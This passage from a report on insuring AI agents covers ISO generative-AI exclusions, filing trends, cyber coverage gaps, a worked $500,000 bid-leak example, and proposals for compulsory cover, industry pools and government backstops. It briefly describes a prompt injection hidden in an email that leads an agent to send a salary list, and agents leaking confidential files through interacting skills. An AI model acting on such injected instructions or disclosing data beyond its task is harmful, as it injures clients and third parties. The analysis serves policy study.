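The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many insurers use. It published generative AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of the three main forms:

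| Form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-operations cover |

The forms are optional but broad. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition covers the model in practically every agent in this report. The phrase "arising out of" requires only a connection, so the exclusion could apply to a claim about a building job because the builder had earlier used AI for one cost estimate.

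W.R. Berkley filed an even broader exclusion that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation in a lawsuit might be enough to remove cover. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a similar clause from an actual policy and advises customers to negotiate, though small firms may find that difficult.

### How many policies exclude AI

Insurers in most American states must file new policy wording with regulators. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state filing records by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Nearly all concerned types of insurance that small businesses buy.

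These are counts of filings, not policies. An insurer that files one form in 50 states creates 50 records, so 4,078 records could come from about 80 nationwide filings. Filing an exclusion also doesn't mean an insurer will use it. AIG filed one but said it had no current plans to use it. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of affected general liability policies in the thousands, which would still be a small share of the American market. Another of Rosanes's headlines that week was *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026).

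Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a news report that they approved more than 80% of requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a disapproval rate below 1%. The two approval rates are consistent if most of the remaining filings were still pending, since regulators would then have approved nearly all of those they decided.

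Exclusions could spread quickly as firms renew their policies, but the evidence doesn't show that most firms have lost cover. A second round may follow, because Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents.

### Cyber insurance and an agent with permission

In August 2026, Reuters journalists interviewed executives at major companies, including insurers, for Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). They found that cyber insurers were mainly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said its cyber policies still cover conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. Some executives were discussing narrower exclusions, including for a single model failure that affects many organisations at once.

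This doesn't contradict the filing data, which mostly covers other kinds of policy. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, also describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover, while some policies for directors' and employers' liability now exclude AI entirely. Fenwick warns that one event can go uncovered by several policies because each has its own exclusion.

The harder problem for cyber insurance is an agent that does damage with access its owner gave it. A cyber policy typically pays after a security event, such as a break-in. The salary list could have leaked in three ways:

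- A thief steals an employee's password and downloads the list. This is the kind of event the policy was written for.
- An attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the agent sends the list. There is an attacker, but the agent used only its own permissions, so cover may depend on how the policy defines unauthorised access.
- Nobody attacks. The agent attaches the list because two skills interact badly. There may be no security event at all.

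Some cyber policies also cover accidental disclosures by "users". CSIS notes that if the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, an accidental disclosure by an AI agent may not be covered. According to Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, standard policies often cover AI-powered attacks on a customer but exclude, or don't address, harm that the customer's own AI does to others. Dedicated AI policies such as Armilla's are meant to fill part of this gap.

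### Following a $500,000 loss

Suppose the small firm with the office assistant helps builders prepare bids. One of the assistant's skills gathers every file related to a project, and another attaches the gathered files when it replies to an email. Each skill is safe alone, but together they send one builder's confidential bid to a rival, which offers a slightly lower price and wins the contract. The first builder loses $500,000 in profit.

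The example makes these assumptions:

- Everyone is in the United States, and legal costs are zero.
- The firm's contract with the builder doesn't limit damages, and a court finds the firm careless.
- The firm can pay $120,000 before it goes out of business.
- Its professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in its work for clients, has a $1 million limit and a $10,000 deductible.
- The builder has no insurance of its own for this loss.

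**The skill authors** gave their skills away, and both skills worked as described. The authors' licence doesn't bind the builder, but the builder's loss is purely financial, so a product liability claim would probably fail and the authors would pay nothing.

**The platform** hosted the skills without choosing the combination, and its terms exclude the firm's losses. It pays nothing either.

**The model developer** would owe the firm at most $2,400 under the contract cap described earlier, and only if the firm proved a breach, which we assume it can't.

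The whole claim therefore lands on **the deployer**, and what happens next depends on its policy.

| Who bears the loss | Silent policy that pays | Policy that excludes AI | Dedicated AI policy with a $250,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill authors, platform and model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm | $10,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Insurer | $490,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Builder | $0 | $380,000 | $130,000 |

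The exclusion gives the firm a stronger reason to test. With a silent policy, the firm bears 2% of the loss, so by the earlier stopping formula it does about 14% of the best amount of testing. With the exclusion, it bears 24% and does about 49%. But the exclusion also leaves the builder with a $380,000 loss when something goes wrong, even though the builder has no say in how much the firm tests.

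A shared failure could also worsen the outcomes in the first column. If the same two skills caused the same loss at 1,000 firms with one insurer, the claims would total $490 million. An insurer with only $245 million could pay just $245,000 per claim if no state fund covered the shortfall. Each firm would pay its $120,000 and close, and each builder would lose $135,000, slightly more than with the dedicated policy.

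### Making insurance compulsory

A law could require any firm that lets an agent act for clients to carry $1 million of cover without an AI exclusion, much as nearly every American state requires drivers to be insured. An isolated loss would then end as in the first column. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report on American liability and insurance, recommends compulsory cover for certain AI applications and strict liability for some kinds of harm.

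*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability insurance at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, which would be $3,000 to $30,000 a year for a $1 million limit. Many small firms, including some careful ones, would probably give up their agents at the upper end of that range.

Trout also doubts that a broad requirement would make AI much safer. Insurers would compete for thousands of small customers and wait for claims data, and they would have little reason to study each customer closely. The largest AI companies could meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The parent's money would still be at stake, but no outsider would check the company's safety.

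His alternative covers only a few leading model developers and only catastrophic losses. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly on the results. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance of AI companies on the nuclear pattern. (Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though AIUC didn't fund the research.)

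A requirement like this could improve the models everyone shares, but it would not help the builder, whose loss came from two skills and was far from catastrophic.

### An industry pool with the government behind it

Companies in a pool agree to share losses too large for any one of them. GovAI's report on insuring agents suggests such a pool, a mutual for model developers, as one way to cover extreme losses. This helps if one developer's model fails while the others keep working. But a pool of three or four developers has very few independent risks to average over, and a weakness common to all their models would cause losses for every member at once.

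Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that AI developers sponsor such bonds.

CSIS would have Congress prepare a government backstop as well, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under that law, each nuclear plant operator carries private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a large accident, and the government stands behind both. For AI, CSIS borrows a sketch from the same report on insuring agents, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the layers would divide losses like this:

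| Total loss | Private cover | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |

The $5 billion row is the earlier case of 10,000 losses of $500,000 each. A backstop would help those victims only if the firms' policies covered AI, so it would have to come with limits on exclusions.

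It would also need a clear trigger. CSIS points out that the United States has roughly a hundred reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while a model fault would surface in thousands of businesses. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion, and they did not settle until January 2024.

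CSIS proposes to define the trigger as a category of model failure. That may be too narrow for agents assembled from parts, because a bad update to a popular mail skill could harm just as many firms without any fault in the model. A trigger based on the size of the loss and any shared cause would cover both kinds of failure, although investigators would still have to find that cause across thousands of different configurations.

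### Would a backstop make developers careless?

The main objection is moral hazard. If the government pays for the worst losses, developers and insurers have less reason to prevent them. CSIS acknowledges that the American backstop for terrorism insurance works partly as a subsidy and that there is evidence of moral hazard. CSIS prefers the nuclear model because private money is used first.

Layers of cover can increase what victims receive while weakening a developer's incentive to test. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets causes a $30 billion loss. With no scheme, it pays $10 billion, a third of the loss, and does about 58% of the best amount of testing. If it belongs to the $20 billion pool with three other developers and they contribute equally, it pays $5 billion, a sixth of the loss, and does about 41% of the best amount. The victims, however, receive the full $30 billion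 instead of $10 billion.

The pool could avoid most of this trade-off by charging the developer at fault half of the $20 billion. That developer would again pay $10 billion, so it would have the same reason to test, and the victims would still receive the full amount. The pool would have to establish who was at fault, which is easier when a model is faulty than when a combination of parts caused the failure.

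A second reply is that insurers can require precautions in return for cover. Trout argues that these requirements can more than offset moral hazard, especially for catastrophes, because companies that can't pay for the damage take too little care even without insurance. Nuclear insurance supports his argument, but cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve security. An agent that gains a new skill every week seems more like the systems cyber insurers cover than like a nuclear plant with resident inspectors.

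Abraham and Sharkey doubt that any of this is necessary. They expect worries about AI insurance to prove exaggerated because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market is forming. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry see the warnings as a campaign to sell new products. CSIS replies that if the optimists are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. That reply overlooks a risk, because a promise of rescue can make companies less careful before anyone collects on it.

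None of the catastrophe schemes would cover the builder's loss if it happened alone, but a compensation fund could. Suppose 10,000 firms each run 40,000 tasks a year, and each year one firm in 1,000 causes a loss that leaves a victim $380,000 short. The fund would need $3.8 million a year, or about one cent per task. But Trout considers funds with a flat levy the worst arrangement for moral hazard, because a firm that tests every pair of skills would pay the same levy as one that tests nothing. Trout finds such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.
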